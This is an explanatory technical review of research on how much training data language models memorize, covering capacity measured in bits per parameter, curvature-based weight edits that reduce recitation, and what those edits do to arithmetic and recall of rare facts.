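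### Counting memorized bits

A model can output a passage from its training data without having memorized it. For example, a model that can add will give the right answer to a sum whether or not it saw that sum in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured how much a model shortens the description of a passage. If a model gives a passage x the probability p(x), a standard compression method can encode the passage in about −log₂ p(x) bits. A reference model supplies a second code length, which represents what general knowledge of such text would allow. The unintended memorization of x is the difference in bits, or zero if the reference model does better:

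max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x)).

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 150 bits of it. If the passage is a sum that both models can work out, both code lengths are short and the difference is close to zero. The result depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes ordinary knowledge of the language look like memorization.

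The ideal reference model is known exactly for random sequences. Morris and colleagues drew each token (the unit of text that a language model reads) at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token takes 11 bits to encode and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. The sequences have no pattern that would allow a shorter encoding, so a model that encodes its training sequences in fewer bits must have memorized something about them.

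They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps, using 2,048 sequences per step. As they added sequences to the training set, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off. The ceiling was roughly proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the information in about 35,700 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store training data.

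At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 46,000 parameters to store the 166,096 bits in a full set of random CIFAR-10 labels. The smallest network in the 2016 experiment had 1.2 million. Image classifiers may have a different capacity per parameter, but that network had far more parameters than this estimate requires.

When a model had more random sequences than it could store, it memorized part of each one. A model trained on about three times as much data as it could hold produced code lengths that followed a bell curve. If it had stored a third of the sequences completely and ignored the rest, as a full lookup table might, the code lengths would have formed two separate groups.

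### Why estimates of capacity differ

The measured capacity is a lower bound, because a model might store more with further training. One of the models stored about 3.6 million bits when trained on 16,000 sequences about 128,000 times each. When trained on 8 million sequences only about 256 times each, it had stored 2 million bits by the end of training.

Other studies report lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) recounts that Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on made-up facts and estimated 2 bits per parameter when the models saw each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a trained model and trained separately, and found that one for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026),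 in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits per parameter when small transformers memorized random labels. The 3.6-bit estimate therefore applies to a particular combination of data, architecture and training, and other combinations can give much lower figures.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer presentations to memorize a random sequence, and that large ones can do it after a single presentation. Training on random sequences also reduced the number of presentations a model needed to memorize new ones. Maennel and colleagues saw a similar speedup in image classifiers trained on random labels, but traced it to structure in the images. Random sequences have no such structure, so the speedup in transformers must have another cause.

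### Text that exceeds a model's capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated passages of web text. Unintended memorization again rose until the data filled the model's capacity, but then fell as they added more text. The loss on new text got worse as the amount of data approached capacity and improved once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store every passage separately has to use information that passages share, and that this leads it to generalize.

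They also gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it completed the passage exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. The rate fell as the training set grew but leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen passages, so by that point correct completions of training passages were no evidence of memorization.

A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, still reproduced a whole Japanese passage from a single token. Of its 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English data. This fits Feldman's argument that rare examples are the ones a learner has to memorize.

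When a language model is trained on enough data relative to its size, its loss on a typical passage no longer shows whether the passage was in the training set. Morris and colleagues tested this by guessing that a model had trained on any passage whose loss was below a cutoff. They fitted a formula that predicts how well such guesses work and used it to choose three training set sizes for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current language models are, the formula predicts a score of 0.5.

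Song and Ye's results show that a model doesn't always have to fill its capacity for memorization before it generalizes. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime, and timed how long models of the same size took to fit random labels containing as many bits as it would take to store the division answers separately. Some small models had more than enough capacity to memorize the answers but learned the rule without delay, and in less time than it took to memorize the random labels.

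Memorization was faster in larger models. If f is the number of bits in the random labels divided by the model's capacity, the number of passes through the data was approximately

12.07 × exp(11.1f),

for f between about 0.02 and 0.51. A model took about 37 passes when the labels filled a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 when they filled half. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing became as fast as learning the rule, though not exactly there. The ability to store the answers is therefore not enough to predict that a model will memorize them first.

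### Why memorization looks flat on average

A capacity measurement doesn't show which weights hold the memorized data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for those weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by measuring how the loss changes as the weights move in different directions.

Take a layer with a weight matrix W, which turns incoming activations a into outputs Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. If we add a small multiple ε of the matrix uvᵀ to W, where u and v have length 1, the loss on one example changes by about ε(g·u)(a·v). Squaring the slope and averaging over many examples gives an estimate of the curvature in this direction:

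E[(g·u)²(a·v)²].

This average comes from the Fisher information matrix. For cross-entropy, that matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, but only if the labels used to compute g are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, so the method needs no labeled data. The Gauss–Newton matrix is a standard substitute for the exact curvature matrix. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that the exact matrix of a neural network is too large to compute and may contain negative curvature.

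The Fisher matrix is also too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces the average of the product with a product of two averages:

E[(g·u)²] × E[(a·v)²].

These require only two matrices with a million entries each, G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions uᵢ with average squares λᵢ, and those of A are directions vⱼ with average squares μⱼ. The estimated curvature for the pair uᵢ, vⱼ is λᵢμⱼ. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats activations and gradients as independent, although *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that they are not independent in practice.

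Earlier studies had found that the loss on an individual memorized example tends to be sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights can destroy the memorized answer. But the loss averaged over a dataset is flatter in directions that matter only for a memorized example than in directions that matter for many examples. Suppose one direction in weight space matters for all of 10,000 examples, each with a curvature of 1, while another matters only for a single memorized example, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second.

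(Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel out. Strictly, they become diluted, since each contribution to the average is a square and can't be negative.)

This result is compatible with the finding of Wu and colleagues that networks trained on wrong labels have higher curvature in their steepest directions. Wu and colleagues compared different networks, whereas Merullo and colleagues compared directions within one network.

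### Removing the flat directions

The edit begins by writing the weight matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

It keeps components in descending order of λᵢμⱼ until they account for at least a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the values of λ are 9 and 1 and those of μ are 4 and 1, the products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which total 50. Keeping at least 60% of the curvature requires only the first component, and keeping 90% requires the first two.

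Merullo and colleagues first tried this on a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. They trained the 86-million-parameter model on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. They then edited the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they also tried keeping only the largest parts of the singular value decomposition, which depends only on the weights. The results are in percent.

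| Network | Gives the random label | Gives the true label of those images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Singular value edit | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Curvature edit | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

After the curvature edit, the network gave the true label for 66.5% of the randomly labeled images, although it had never trained on those true labels. This is somewhat lower than its accuracy on new images, so it may have been classifying the mislabeled images as if they were new. As in Liu and Lu's filtered networks, the weights still contained the general solution even though the network had memorized the random labels.

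The edit also improved the network's accuracy on new images by 4.7 percentage points. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

### Less recitation in a language model

Merullo and colleagues next edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available training data. They collected 1,000 passages that the model had memorized, meaning that it could predict the next 48 tokens from the first 64. They chose the settings using half of these passages and tested on the other half. In a separate test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

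For comparison, they also used BalancedSubnet, which takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The last column gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Model | Recites training passages (%) | Recites quotations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
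| Singular value edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

The curvature edit worked much better than BalancedSubnet on quotations that neither method had used. But the singular value edit did about as well, with slightly lower perplexity, so this comparison provides little evidence that curvature is needed to find memorized data in the 7B model. The case for curvature is stronger in the vision transformer and in OLMo-2 1B. OLMo-2 1B recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular value edit.

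Quotations may have survived the edit more often because eight tokens are easier to reproduce exactly than 48. Famous quotations also probably appear many times in the training data, which would make the directions that store them less flat on average.

The edit raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 in the loss per token. The edited model also still partly reproduced some passages. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter book, it placed Privet Drive in London and then continued almost as in the original.

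### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on various tasks and found that the share of its original score it kept varied widely. The table gives the range of these shares for each kind of task, with one example and its scores in percent.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
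| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Questions without a source text | 74–86% | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Math | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |

The comparison is clearest on the two versions of TriviaQA, where the edit hurt performance less when the answer was in the provided text than when the model had to recall it from its weights.

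These ranges cover selected tasks, and the full results vary more. The model's score on a direction-following task fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, only 88% of the original. Its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a much larger loss than the range given for math. Across all 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the average fell from 49.9% to 47.5%.

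Among facts, the model lost very little accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78% of its accuracy on the heads of companies, one of the rarest kinds in the comparison. Low curvature thus seems to indicate that a model rarely uses something, whether or not the model has memorized a particular passage.

### What the loss of arithmetic means

On one word problem, the edit damaged the model's arithmetic but not its plan for solving it. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned as the original did and got 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

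Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables. The model had room to store an addition table. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible sums, so storing every answer separately would take about 76,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 21,000 of the model's 7 billion parameters.

But an actual procedure for addition could also depend on flat directions. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of general training text. If few of those tokens required arithmetic, the weights that perform addition would have low average curvature even if they could add numbers the model had never seen together. Merullo and colleagues mention this possibility and say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on flat directions.

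*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found such a procedure in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for days of the week.

As in the networks trained on modular addition, this mechanism represents numbers as positions on circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circles for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 6 and 8, the model computes remainders of 0, 4 and 4 on the first three circles. Those remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the largest circle helps pick out 14. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model's answers changed accordingly, but the researchers had to make the signals many times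 stronger than normal.

Other researchers think language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each covering certain numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts this view with the view that models use a single coherent algorithm. Such rules would also differ from stored answers.

The result from Llama makes it more plausible that the edit damaged a real procedure, but it doesn't show what happened in OLMo-2, which may add differently. Estimating curvature again on text full of varied sums could help test this. The weights of a general procedure would then be used in many examples and have high average curvature, while weights that stored a single sum would still have low curvature. Until then, the drop in math scores is weak evidence that the model had memorized its answers.

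### Limits and later methods

Merullo and colleagues used passages they knew the model had memorized to decide which layers to edit and how strongly, although the curvature edit itself needs no list of passages to forget. Someone without known memorized passages would have to make those choices another way. The researchers don't claim the edit erases memorized data completely, since further training may bring it back. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model's exact matches grew from an average of 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

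Goodfire tested only two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. It lists the effect on more capable models, and on advanced mathematics rather than arithmetic, among the open questions.

*CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC, but confines new edits to low-curvature directions to disturb a model's general abilities as little as possible. According to Merullo and colleagues' results, these directions also hold rare facts and support arithmetic, so such edits might still damage abilities that few examples test. *AI Engram* (2026) derives a related edit for removing data, but it requires specifying which data to remove. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the inputs of image generators. Average curvature tracked memorization during training but could not show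 when memorization began.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) tested several newer language models by comparing the probability each gives to a token with the probability from a reference model that had seen less of the text. If a model has memorized the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models may predict "is", but only the one that memorized it will predict the digits. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the 10% of tokens with the largest differences accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage over the reference model.

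Their method corrects a model's activations only when they resemble those at such tokens, and it does not change the weights. In Pythia-6.9B, it cut the share of test passages that the model recited from 89.3% to 7.0%, but raised perplexity by 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the reproduction of personal records from 77% to 1% when there were three copies of each record, and only from 100% to 84% when there were eight. Zhang, Shang and Li did not compare their method with the curvature edit, which raised perplexity by 20% in OLMo-2 7B, so it is unclear which would do less damage in the same model.
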